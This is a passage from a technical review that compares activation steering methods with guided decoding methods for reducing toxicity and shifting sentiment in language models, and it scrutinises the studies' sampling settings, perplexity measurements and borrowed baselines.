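| PREADD-S, OPT | −12% | +46 points | +48 points |
| PREADD-D, OPT | −20% | not tested | not tested |

Activation addition now falls behind PREADD-D on toxicity and level with FUDGE. FUDGE's figure may be a little flattering, because Pei and colleagues let it choose only among the 100 most probable tokens but put no such limit on plain OPT. For sentiment on OPT, both guided decoding methods gain more than activation addition in both directions. (In an appendix, Turner and colleagues put activation addition's gain from negative to positive on OPT at 21 points, but their table supports only 12.)

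The gains from negative to positive are hard to interpret because the two groups report different success rates for plain OPT. Turner and colleagues found that plain OPT turned negative reviews positive 44.5% of the time, three times the rate Pei and colleagues reported. Turner's group noticed the discrepancy and tried several sampling settings, including those Pei's group used, but still found this direction much easier.

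The sentiment classifier is a more likely cause. Pei and colleagues used a BERT model trained on IMDb reviews, while Turner and colleagues used SiEBERT, a general sentiment classifier that may label more of the lukewarm continuations as positive. When Turner and colleagues later switched to a third classifier and different sampling settings, unsteered LLaMA-3's success rate from negative to positive fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, about the same as its rate from positive to negative.

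A higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Activation addition on OPT gained 12 of the 55.5 points available, or 21%, while PREADD-S gained 48 of 86, or 56%. The classifiers still differ, but PREADD-S's advantage is too large to come only from a lower starting point.

### Why the perplexities differ so much

Turner and colleagues sampled with top-p = 0.3, while Pei and colleagues ran PREADD and plain OPT without any cut-off. A top-p of 0.3 is very strict. In the earlier example of "The film was", it would leave only "great", which had a probability of 47%. If a scoring model assigned the same probabilities, the average perplexity at that position would be 3.3 with unrestricted sampling and 2.1 with the cut-off. The effect is larger with a real vocabulary, where the cut-off also removes thousands of improbable tokens.

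The two sets of results for plain OPT give an idea of the size of this effect:

| Plain OPT | Pei and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random toxicity prompts | 49.9 | 8.9 |
| IMDb, positive reviews | 51.3 | 8.95 |
| IMDb, negative reviews | 49.6 | 9.38 |

The same model, without any control, had five to six times the perplexity in Pei and colleagues' experiments. PREADD-D's 56.6 is only 13% above its own baseline, whereas activation addition's 13.8 is 55% above. Scaling PREADD-D's perplexity by the ratio of the baselines gives

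56.6 × 8.9 / 49.9 ≈ 10.1

which is lower than activation addition's. The same calculation for PREADD-S on IMDb gives about 12 and 13, compared with 24 and 21 for activation addition. These are rough estimates, since nobody knows whether PREADD's perplexity would fall in proportion under stricter sampling, or what would happen to its success rate. They do make it unlikely that PREADD damages the text more.

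Turner and colleagues state that PREADD makes fluency seven times worse and activation addition makes it 1.5 to 3 times worse. The factor of seven comes from dividing PREADD-S's perplexity by Turner and colleagues' own baseline for OPT. Dividing by Pei and colleagues' baseline gives about 1.3. On highly toxic prompts, Pei and colleagues' human raters called 56.5% of PREADD-S's continuations fluent, compared with 61.5% of plain OPT's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

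Sampling is probably the main cause of the gap between the baselines, but the scoring models also differed. Pei and colleagues used OpenAI's original davinci model, since discontinued, and Turner and colleagues used its successor, davinci-002. It is unclear which way this pushed the scores. A cut-off can matter a lot even when the scoring model stays the same. FUDGE's perplexity on random prompts was 22.1, less than half that of plain OPT, and Pei and colleagues attribute this to its cut-off of 100 tokens.

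### Other differences between the experiments

Turner and colleagues disclose the differences in sampling and scoring models in their reproducibility section. They chose their sampling settings before running any experiments, so there is no sign that they picked them to win this comparison. The settings could still have helped activation addition, because a strict cut-off excludes rare insults. This should lower average toxicity on ordinary prompts, although it could raise toxicity where an insult is the most likely next word.

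They also used a frequency penalty of 1.0, while Pei and colleagues used none. The penalty subtracts 1 from a token's logit for each time the token has already appeared, and each subtraction cuts the token's odds by almost two thirds. This discourages repetition, including repeated swearing, and probably raises perplexity slightly. It may be particularly useful for activation addition, because Turner and colleagues recommend a higher penalty when words from the steering prompts appear too often in the output.

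Turner and colleagues also scored their texts after Pei and colleagues had published their results, and the Perspective API gave the same text lower toxicity scores over time. The later scoring may have favoured activation addition, and could explain part of the difference in OPT's baseline.

The Air-Decoding score comes from a different test. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium on 203 prompts from the "challenging" subset, after removing toxic prompts. They generated 20 continuations of 50 tokens for each prompt, sampling each token from the 200 most probable, and measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large. Turner and colleagues list the score among results for 1,000 random prompts. A toxicity of 0.185 on challenging prompts may represent better control than 0.112 on random ones.

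A copying error also favours PREADD-D. Pei and colleagues' paper gives its relevance as 0.284. The 0.326 copied instead is its toxicity score on a different set of prompts. The correct value is still only 0.017 below plain OPT's in the same experiment, while activation addition lowered relevance by 0.040.

The range of competing methods was also narrow. FUDGE is the only method in the comparison that uses a separately trained discriminator on the same base model, and GeDi, DExperts and RAD are missing. Turner and colleagues left out another method, with a reported toxicity of 0.043, partly because they could not reproduce the result and partly because they thought its perplexity of 54.6 was too high for practical use. But they included PREADD-D, which has a perplexity of 56.6.

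Their significance test does not solve these problems. It compares repeated runs of activation addition with the best borrowed score, which it treats as exact. The borrowed score also has sampling error, and Pei and colleagues found no significant difference between FUDGE and either version of PREADD on random prompts. Even a test that allowed for this error could not separate the effect of steering from the effect of a different cut-off.

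The comparison with guided decoding does not establish which approach is better. The comparisons between steered and unsteered models are more reliable, because Turner and colleagues ran both under the same conditions. In these, steering with one pair of words reduced toxicity and shifted sentiment in both OPT and LLaMA-3, with some loss of fluency and relevance.

### The rerun on one model

For the ICLR version, Turner and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves on LLaMA-3-8B, without a top-p cut-off. They used 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, added a second toxicity test based on /pol/, a politics board on the website 4chan, and repeated the IMDb test. They also added language model arithmetic (LMA), with and without a classifier, and Self-Debias, which contrasts a model's predictions under two prompts. Each cell gives the attribute score, followed by perplexity in brackets:

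| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.127 (16.0) | 0.323 (19.3) | 0.207 (17.2) | 0.200 (18.5) |
| Activation addition | 0.101 (20.4) | 0.305 (48.0) | 0.395 (29.2) | 0.349 (29.3) |
| FUDGE | 0.103 (16.2) | 0.269 (20.5) | 0.367 (17.9) | 0.302 (19.8) |
| PREADD | 0.099 (16.7) | 0.234 (19.3) | 0.420 (19.3) | 0.339 (19.1) |
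| LMA | 0.104 (15.8) | 0.232 (17.9) | 0.423 (16.7) | 0.378 (16.7) |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 (16.1) | 0.205 (18.7) | 0.471 (17.0) | 0.459 (17.5) |
| Self-Debias | 0.123 (18.2) | 0.299 (22.8) | 0.275 (18.5) | 0.236 (20.4) |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition reduces toxicity about as much as FUDGE and PREADD do. On /pol/ it reduces toxicity by only 6%, the least of the six methods, and more than doubles perplexity. On sentiment it beats FUDGE in both directions and roughly matches PREADD, but it has the highest perplexity in all four tests. LMA with a classifier has the best attribute score in all four, and its perplexity is never more than 1% above that of the uncontrolled model.

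PREADD's perplexity is also no longer high. On IMDb it is 3% to 12% above the uncontrolled model's, compared with 58% to 69% for activation addition. This agrees with the rough correction for OPT and suggests that activation addition's fluency advantage in the October 2024 tables came mainly from the sampling settings.

Turner and colleagues say they withdrew the claim partly because stronger methods had been released. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dekoninck and colleagues had published language model arithmetic in 2023, well before the October 2024 version. PREADD, which activation addition had seemed to beat on toxicity, also matched it once both ran on the same model.

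The rerun still tests each method at only one setting. For activation addition, this means adding the vector at layer 6 with a control strength of 3. Perplexity is measured with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model that generated the text, so the scores probably favour methods that stay close to that model's usual output. Testing each method across a range of settings, and measuring perplexity with an unrelated model, could change the size of activation addition's deficit. But the results would have to change a great deal to put activation addition ahead of LMA with a classifier, which had better control and lower perplexity in every test.

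## Which approach reduces toxicity more?

Activation addition reduced toxicity less than language model arithmetic, but it takes its vector from a single pair of words, so this result is weak evidence against activation steering in general. DeStein is a stronger example of the approach, since it averages over 20 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and shifts every attention head. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared it with several guided decoding methods on GPT-2 Large. They took 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of each, with the same sampling settings for every method (temperature 1, top-p = 0.9). They scored all the continuations with the same version of the Perspective API.

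| Method | Family | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 0.557 | 57% | 27 |
| GeDi | Guided decoding | 0.416 | 31% | 68 |
| Goodtriever | Guided decoding | 0.314 | 17% | 45 |
| DExperts | Guided decoding | 0.270 | 9% | 74 |
| Toxification Reversal | Activation steering | 0.360 | 24% | 41 |
| DeStein | Activation steering | 0.203 | 6% | 38 |

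DeStein, which steers activations, has the lowest toxicity and the lowest perplexity of the five methods. Toxification Reversal also steers activations, but its text is more toxic than that of DExperts or Goodtriever. Goodtriever adjusts the next-token probabilities by looking up similar passages in a store of labelled comments.

DeStein's lead over DExperts does not depend on its control strength. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, Li, Jiang and colleagues varied α:

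| α | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.426 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 0.270 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 0.107 | 66 |

At α = 0.3, DeStein has the same toxicity as DExperts had in the main test, and less than half the perplexity. At α = 0.6, DeStein's toxicity is 60% lower than DExperts', and its perplexity is slightly lower.

How much steering reduces toxicity depends on where the vector is added and which texts it comes from. When Li, Jiang and colleagues shifted the outputs of the feed-forward networks instead of the attention heads, toxicity was 0.404 and perplexity 148. Both were worse than for any method in the first table, except that GeDi was slightly more toxic. They also replaced the model's own toxic texts with pairs from ParaDetox, a public collection of toxic sentences and polite rewrites. At a perplexity of 32, toxicity was then 0.327, compared with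 0.270 for the usual pairs. Replacing the probe weights with equal weights for every head made little difference, changing toxicity from 0.203 to 0.207.

Li, Jiang and colleagues also asked two language models to choose between continuations for 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred DeStein to DExperts in 79% of cases, and Gemini in 63%, with 16% ties. The template for the judges put DeStein's text first, so a tendency to favour the first option may have inflated these figures, unless the researchers also ran the comparison in reverse. The judges also gave a single verdict on toxicity and relevance together, so the results don't show which of the two led them to prefer DeStein.

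### Why does DExperts have a perplexity of 74 in one study and 32 in another?

Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, measured a perplexity of 32 for it on the same base model. They used only non-toxic prompts, but this explains little of the gap, because DExperts' perplexity was still 67 on the non-toxic half of Li, Jiang and colleagues' prompts:

| Non-toxic prompts | Liu and colleagues | Li, Jiang and colleagues |
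|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, no control | 0.527 | 0.401 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 |
| Perplexity, no control | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Perplexity, DExperts | 32.4 | 67.0 |

Plain GPT-2 Large has almost the same perplexity in both studies, so the scoring model and the general sampling settings can't be responsible either, and the difference must come from how each group ran DExperts. One likely cause is when the top-p cut-off is applied. Liu and colleagues apply it before they add the expert and anti-expert logits. If a program applies it to the combined distribution instead, the experts can boost tokens that have a very low base probability. For example, at α = 2, a token with a base probability of 0.0005 and an expert-to-anti-expert ratio of 20 would get a weight of 0.0005 × 20² = 0.2.

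The variety of the text fits this explanation. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiment, DExperts produced more distinct words than any other method, including the uncontrolled model, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment it matched the uncontrolled model. A higher control strength could also have contributed, since DExperts reduced toxicity by 50% in the later study and 40% in the original, but the evidence in the two papers doesn't establish either explanation.

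DeStein's advantage in fluency is therefore uncertain. It raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 39%, from 24.9 to 34.6, while DExperts raised it by 27% when its own developers ran it. DeStein's advantage in toxicity is more certain, because it reduced toxicity on these prompts by 65%, more than either figure for DExperts. At α = 0.3, DeStein roughly halved toxicity while raising perplexity by about 18%, so it would probably keep some of its lead even against the original version of DExperts.

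A separate problem is that GeDi's perplexity of 68 doesn't match its figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts. For the other methods, the main figure is the average of those two, but GeDi's are 63.7 and 25.5, which average 44.6. The 25.5 is probably the mistake, since Liu and colleagues measured 60 for GeDi on non-toxic prompts. Li, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless cite GeDi as the exception to their finding that detoxification raises perplexity even when the prompt is harmless.

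### Can a reward model match DeStein?

The DeStein experiment leaves out RAD, which adds a reward model's score to the logits of the leading candidates. Saglam and Kalogerias included it when they reran the older methods on GPT-2 Large. They used the 1,199 "challenging" prompts and drew three continuations of each at temperature 0.1. They ran RAD at several strengths and left DeStein, DExperts and GeDi at their default settings. The toxic rate is their name for toxicity probability:

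| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.3 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.7 |

DeStein and RAD have about the same average maximum toxicity at equal perplexity, but RAD does better on toxic rate. At β = 100, it produced toxic text for fewer prompts than DeStein, with lower perplexity.

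One probable reason RAD closes the gap is that Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted its strength. At β = 100, a difference of 0.01 between two rewards shifts the logits by 1, and a difference of 0.3 shifts them by 30, enough to outweigh almost any difference in the base model's own logits. DExperts ran only at an α that its developers had chosen for temperature 1. DeStein also ran at one setting, but its developers had chosen that setting for GPT-2 Large and for prompts from the same dataset.

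The second reason is that RAD does little when there is nothing to correct. If all the candidates for the next token get the same reward, RAD adds the same amount to each logit, which the softmax cancels out. DeStein adds its vector whether or not the text is becoming toxic. The difference should be clearest on milder prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias tested two sets on which plain GPT-2 Large seldom produces anything toxic, AttaQ (adversarial questions) and BOLD (a dataset for measuring bias).

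| Method | AttaQ: maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | BOLD: maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.179 | 7.2% | 3.4 | 0.059 | 1.4% | 4.8 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.099 | 0.7% | 3.7 | 0.033 | 0.0% | 4.9 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.057 | 0.9% | 10.2 | 0.033 | 0.0% | 7.9 |
| DeStein | 0.055 | 0.8% | 5.8 | 0.020 | 0.0% | 7.2 |

On BOLD, RAD at β = 75 and DeStein both eliminate toxic continuations, but RAD raises perplexity by 3% and DeStein by 50%. On AttaQ, their toxic rates are nearly the same, and RAD's text is again more fluent.

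DeStein, however, has a lower average maximum toxicity than RAD on both sets, even when RAD uses β = 300, and its perplexity is also lower. But most of this advantage comes from text that was already harmless. Few readers would notice the difference between toxicity scores of 0.03 and 0.02, whereas a 50% rise in perplexity may well be noticeable. The toxic rate is more useful for someone who mainly wants to prevent abusive text, and RAD does better on that measure on these prompts.

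Li, Jiang and colleagues recognise this weakness of a fixed shift and suggest combining DeStein with a toxicity classifier, so that steering applies only when the classifier detects a problem. This would mean running a discriminator during generation, which DeStein was meant to avoid, though perhaps only once per prompt instead of at every token.

### How temperature affects the comparison

A temperature of 0.1 makes generation almost deterministic, and this can make a method that changes the logits look either useless or perfect. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one toxic and one harmless, and the toxic one leads by 3 logits. A control method lowers its logit by some amount, and the program then divides both logits by the temperature and applies the softmax:

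| Reduction in the toxic token's logit | Probability of the toxic token at T = 1 | At T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 73% | 100% |
| 4 | 27% | 0% |

At temperature 1, a reduction of 2 already helps. At temperature 0.1, the same reduction has no visible effect because the toxic token still leads, but a reduction of 4 removes the token completely. If the program divides by the temperature before applying the control, the toxic token's lead grows to 30 and even a reduction of 4 does nothing.

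This probably explains why DExperts hardly worked in Saglam and Kalogerias's test. Its logit differences may have been too small to change which token was most likely. Its cut-off could have made things worse, because if the program applies the temperature first, a single token will often hold more than 90% of the probability and be the only one left to choose from.

Low temperature does not weaken every logit method, however. In an appendix, Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD, SASA and their own method, TIDE, at temperature 1 with 25 continuations per prompt. These are the toxic rates on the challenging prompts, with RAD and SASA at β = 100:

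| Method | GPT-2 Large, T = 0.1 | GPT-2 Large, T = 1 | Qwen3-4B, T = 0.1 | Qwen3-4B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 64% | 99% | 30% | 64% |
| SASA | 62% | 44% | 29% | 60% |
| RAD | 5% | 23% | 5% | 49% |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

Like the small reduction in the example, SASA on GPT-2 Large works only at the higher temperature. RAD, by contrast, reduces the toxic rate on Qwen3-4B by more than four fifths at temperature 0.1 but by less than a quarter at temperature 1. Its adjustments are large enough to change which token is most likely, and sampling at low temperature almost always picks the new one. At temperature 1, toxic tokens keep some of their probability and have 25 chances to appear. Because the sample sizes differ, it is hard to say how much of the change is due to temperature. Temperature also can't be SASA's only problem, because SASA barely works on Qwen3-4B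 at either setting.

TIDE's zeros are not comparable with the other results, because TIDE tunes each prompt against the Perspective API, which also scores the outputs. On GPT-2 Large at temperature 1, TIDE's average maximum toxicity is modestly lower than RAD's (0.324 against 0.366), but its perplexity is higher (14.0 against 12.2).

The same threshold applies to activation steering, since at low temperature a steering vector also has no effect unless it changes which token is most likely. DeStein's default strength was evidently enough to do this. DExperts might have done much better at a higher strength, so its poor result at temperature 0.1 is not evidence against guided decoding in general.

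The appendix does not include DeStein, so we can't tell from it whether DeStein and RAD would also perform about equally at temperature 1. Separate experiments suggest they might. With 25 continuations per prompt, RAD at β = 100 cut GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity by 61% in Deng and Raffel's test, and DeStein cut it by 65% on non-toxic prompts. The sampling settings differed, but the starting toxicity scores, 0.384 and 0.401, were close.

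### Conflicting results for language model arithmetic

Larger models give a less consistent picture. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared DeStein with language model arithmetic on three base models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic prompts. The cells give expected maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
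| No control | 0.539 (18) | 0.622 (16) | 0.506 (14) |
| Language model arithmetic | 0.444 (not given) | 0.501 (not given) | 0.408 (not given) |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.413 (84) | 0.559 (75) | 0.386 (85) |
| DeStein | 0.296 (29) | 0.437 (33) | 0.291 (18) |

DeStein had the lowest toxicity on all three models. It was least effective on OPT, where two thirds of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation and perplexity doubled. Toxification Reversal was reasonably fluent on GPT-2 Large, but on these three models its perplexity was four to six times that of the uncontrolled model.

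Li, Jiang and colleagues give no perplexity for arithmetic because it used a different decoding strategy, which they thought made comparing fluency unfair. That difference can also change toxicity, so the toxicity scores are not fully comparable either.

They used a formula recommended by the developers of language model arithmetic:

M − 0.99 · union(M_toxic, M) + 0.01 · C

Here M_toxic is a model of toxic text and C is a toxicity classifier. The small weights are misleading, because the method divides everything by the sum of the weights on the two model terms, 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If a token is at least as likely under M as under M_toxic, the first two terms leave its probability unchanged apart from rescaling. If it is more likely under M_toxic, they divide its probability by

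(P_toxic / P)⁹⁹

A token that is 5% more likely under the toxic model therefore becomes about 125 times less likely. The classifier has a weight of 1, as in Bayes' rule. Because the formula penalizes small differences between the models so heavily, its effect depends on whether M_toxic differs from M only in toxicity.

Zhang and colleagues tested arithmetic against activation addition and their own method, GCAV. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in its base and chat versions. These are the average toxicity scores on 1,000 highly toxic prompts, with perplexity in brackets:

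| Method | Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 base |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 (13.7) | 0.415 (6.2) |
| Activation addition | 0.162 (34.1) | 0.403 (6.6) |
| Language model arithmetic | 0.163 (6.8) | 0.214 (173.9) |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 (8.2) | 0.349 (4.4) |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 (21.3) | 0.396 (5.5) |

The two versions of GCAV differ in which prompts they use to train the probe. GCAV-Input uses the activations for all the contrasting prompts, while GCAV-Output uses only those for prompts whose responses were toxic or harmless as intended.

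On the base model, arithmetic nearly halved toxicity, but many of its responses were short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "Why?" or "Me too", so Zhang and colleagues excluded it from the ranking. Activation addition stayed fluent but reduced toxicity by only 3%, too little to make it a clear winner. On the chat model, the two methods produced equally toxic text, but arithmetic's perplexity was a fifth of activation addition's. Arithmetic also had lower perplexity when Zhang and colleagues scored the continuations without their prompts, at 79 against 100.

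The base model's poor text is probably not due to an inherent flaw in arithmetic. When Turner and colleagues ran arithmetic on LLaMA-3-8B, also a base model, its perplexity on ordinary prompts stayed within about 1% of the uncontrolled model's. Zhang and colleagues say, when discussing sentiment, that arithmetic needs carefully designed formulas. With a filter as sharp as the one above, an unsuitable model of toxic text could easily remove most sensible continuations and leave "Why?".

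GCAV's better results are more informative about activation steering. On the chat model, GCAV-Input reduced toxicity by about a third, three times as much as activation addition, and with much lower perplexity. On the base model, GCAV's reductions were only 16% and 4%. GCAV adjusts the shift to each prompt, but it also takes its direction from about 100 pairs of prompts instead of one, so the comparison with activation addition doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment.

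### LM-Steer and its borrowed baselines

LM-Steer, which adds a vector computed from the text at the end of the model, falls between the two families. In its detoxification table, Han and colleagues report results on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 0.527 | 52% | 25.5 |
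| GeDi | 0.363 | 22% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 13% | 32.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.365 | 21% | 21.1 |
| Soft blacklist | 0.270 | 15% | 18.3 |
| LM-Steer on GPT-2 Medium | 0.215 | 6% | 43.6 |
| LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large | 0.249 | 9% | 28.3 |

The first three rows are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. Han and colleagues appear to have copied them, but the Perspective API had since started giving lower toxicity scores, which favours LM-Steer. Li, Jiang and colleagues later measured 0.401 for uncontrolled GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, instead of 0.527. Relative to that figure, LM-Steer's 0.249 would be a 38% reduction, about the same as the 40% DExperts achieved in its original experiment. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of non-toxic prompts were different.

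The perplexities are not comparable either, because Liu and colleagues scored their texts with GPT-2 XL, while Han and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which also generated much of the text. A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. This may be why LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, and the soft blacklist both seem more fluent than GPT-2 without any control.

Han and colleagues also list the three sizes of DExperts as if they were sizes of the model being controlled, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model throughout and varied only the size of the experts. The safest comparison in the table is therefore between LM-Steer and the soft blacklist, which Han and colleagues built themselves. LM-Steer's output is less toxic but has higher perplexity, so the two methods may be at different points on a similar trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

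Human raters saw little difference in toxicity between LM-Steer and DExperts. Four students each compared 50 continuations from LM-Steer with 50 from DExperts, giving 200 judgements. They rated LM-Steer's text less toxic in 48 cases (24%) and DExperts' text less toxic in 39 (19.5%), with the rest tied. A gap of nine could easily be due to chance. The result against plain GPT-2 was almost the same, at 49 to 38, although Han and colleagues describe LM-Steer as significantly less toxic. The raters found LM-Steer's text more relevant to the prompt in 32% of cases and DExperts' text more relevant in 11.5%, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance.

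### ITI has not faced guided decoding here

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed toxicity results for inference-time intervention (ITI), but they did not compare it with a guided decoding method. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of prompts and scored the outputs with Detoxify. ITI with probe-selected heads lowered average toxicity in all 12 combinations of model and prompt set, by 5% to 41% and typically by around 15%. Selecting the heads with their causal method raised the range to 10% to 49%.

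On the larger Vicuna-13B, ITI had almost no effect. In four settings, average toxicity ranged from 4% below the uncontrolled model's to 1% above it.

A small human evaluation agrees in direction with the automatic scores for the smaller models. Two of the researchers rated 60 continuations per method from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced which text. They judged 24% of the uncontrolled texts toxic, compared with 20% for ITI and 18% for the causal selection. The difference between no control and ITI is about two texts out of 60.

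ITI's choice of heads may be part of the problem. Wang and colleagues also tested switching off heads without adding a steering vector. Switching off the 36 heads with the highest causal ranking lowered toxicity by 16%. Switching off the 36 with the most accurate probes lowered it by only 4% and more than doubled perplexity. Heads whose probes detect toxicity well can evidently matter more for producing fluent text than toxic text.

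None of these comparisons includes CAA, one of the best-known steering methods. DeStein is the closest substitute, since it also averages differences over contrast pairs. But it shifts the outputs of all attention heads, while CAA shifts the residual stream at one layer. DeStein performed badly when its vectors were added to the feed-forward networks, so we can't assume its results carry over to CAA.

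### Rankings that hold in more than one study

Li, Jiang and colleagues and Saglam and Kalogerias both ran four of the same methods on GPT-2 Large, the first at temperature 1 and the second at temperature 0.1. Few of the rankings agree:

| Comparison | Less toxic at temperature 1 | Less toxic at temperature 0.1 | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeStein and GeDi | DeStein | DeStein | DeStein at 1, GeDi at 0.1 |
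| DeStein and DExperts | DeStein | DeStein | DeStein at 1, DExperts at 0.1 |
| DeStein and Toxification Reversal | DeStein | DeStein | DeStein at 1, mixed at 0.1 |
| DExperts and GeDi | DExperts | GeDi | GeDi at 1, mixed at 0.1 |
| Toxification Reversal and GeDi | Toxification Reversal | Depends on the prompts | Toxification Reversal at 1, GeDi on milder prompts at 0.1 |

DeStein produced less toxic text than the other three methods in both studies, and did so on all three sets of prompts in the second. Saglam and Kalogerias had no stake in DeStein, so their result is an independent replication. They did not replicate DeStein's advantage in fluency. DExperts was the best of the other three methods in the first study but the worst in the second, most likely because its control strength was too low for the temperature.

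Toxicity varies more within each family than between their best methods. At temperature 0.1 on the challenging prompts, average maximum toxicity ranges from 0.116 to 0.334 for activation steering and from 0.134 to 0.579 for guided decoding, counting RAD and SASA at β = 100. Choosing DeStein over Toxification Reversal, or a well-tuned RAD over DExperts at its default strength, would reduce GPT-2's toxicity far more than choosing one family over the other.

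## Which approach controls sentiment and topic better?

When Turner and colleagues reran several methods on LLaMA-3-8B, language model arithmetic reversed the sentiment of film reviews more often than activation addition did. As with toxicity, the steering method tested was one of the simplest. More elaborate steering methods have done better on sentiment, though not consistently. There is hardly any direct evidence on topic control.

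### Sentiment on the DExperts prompts

Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer on the sentiment prompts that Liu and colleagues collected for DExperts. They trained it on the same Stanford film reviews used to train the DExperts models and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage of continuations with the target sentiment. LM-Steer, the soft blacklist and LoRA used GPT-2 Large, and DExperts used its large expert models.

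| Method | Negative prompts, target positive | Neutral prompts, target positive | Perplexity | Positive prompts, target negative | Neutral prompts, target negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 50 | 29 | 1 | 50 | 29 |
| LM-Steer | 41 | 91 | 41 | 45 | 92 | 58 |
| DExperts | 36 | 94 | 46 | 64 | 96 | 46 |
| GeDi | 27 | 86 | 58 | 60 | 91 | 84 |
| PPLM | 9 | 53 | 142 | 10 | 61 | 182 |
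| Soft blacklist | 26 | 86 | 99 | 26 | 86 | 51 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 7 | 27 | 159 | 42 | 80 | 192 |

LM-Steer is slightly better than DExperts at producing positive continuations of negative prompts, succeeding 41% of the time against 36%. DExperts is clearly better at producing negative continuations of positive prompts, succeeding 64% of the time against 45%. Averaged over these two hard tests, DExperts succeeds 50% of the time, GeDi 44% and LM-Steer 43%. All three do well on neutral prompts, where DExperts also leads. PPLM has little effect on sentiment and by far the worst perplexity of the three discriminator-guided methods.

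LM-Steer's lower perplexity for positive text is not good evidence of better fluency. As in the toxicity test, the two papers measured perplexity with different models. LM-Steer's positive texts also had about 18% fewer distinct words for their length than DExperts' texts, and repetition can lower perplexity.

Han and colleagues rank LM-Steer first for positive sentiment, but its best scores come from smaller models. On negative prompts, it reached 57% with both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to select these prompts, so a smaller model would probably continue some of them positively even without control. Part of the 57% may therefore not be due to LM-Steer.

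The LoRA result is also a poor guide to how well fine-tuning works, because something evidently went wrong in training or generation. When the target was positive, neutral prompts led to positive text only 27% of the time with LoRA, compared with 50% for the uncontrolled model.

LM-Steer is only indirect evidence about steering hidden layers, because it edits the output embeddings. Han and colleagues leave the hidden layers to future work. The soft blacklist, which acts like a fixed vector added after the last layer, succeeded in only 26% of the hard cases in either direction. A vector added at a middle layer could do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

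Newer guided decoding methods have improved on DExperts. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, report results for their own method, SF-GEN, and for RECT, an earlier method from the same group. Both estimate the chance that a candidate token will lead to a finished text with the unwanted sentiment, and use it to limit the token's probability:

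P(token) ≤ 1 − P(unwanted text | token)

In the earlier example, "awful" had a base probability of 0.50 and a 10% chance of leading to positive text, so the rule would limit its probability to 0.10. "Great" and "fine" are already below their limits of 0.9 and 0.6, so they would change only when the program rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. The results would be 0.33 for "great", 0.50 for "fine" and 0.17 for "awful". Multiplying by the classifier score instead would have raised "great" relative to "fine".

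| Method | Negative prompts, target positive | Perplexity | Positive prompts, target negative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 52 | 47 | 74 | 50 |
| SF-GEN | 47 | 49 | 70 | 35 |

SF-GEN and RECT both beat DExperts and LM-Steer on GPT-2 Large in both directions. However, SF-GEN's training data gave it an advantage. Cao and colleagues trained it on about two million GPT-2 continuations of prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, labelled by the same sentiment classifier that scored the test. DExperts learned from about 8,000 human-labelled film reviews. RECT probably had a similar advantage to SF-GEN, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from limiting probabilities.

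### Film reviews on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues compared steering with guided decoding more directly. They cut 1,000 negative IMDb reviews to their first 32 tokens and used each method to continue them positively. They scored the results with SiEBERT, the classifier Turner and colleagues used in their original experiment.

| Method | Llama 2 Chat: success | Perplexity | Llama 2 base: success | Perplexity |
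|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Language model arithmetic | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
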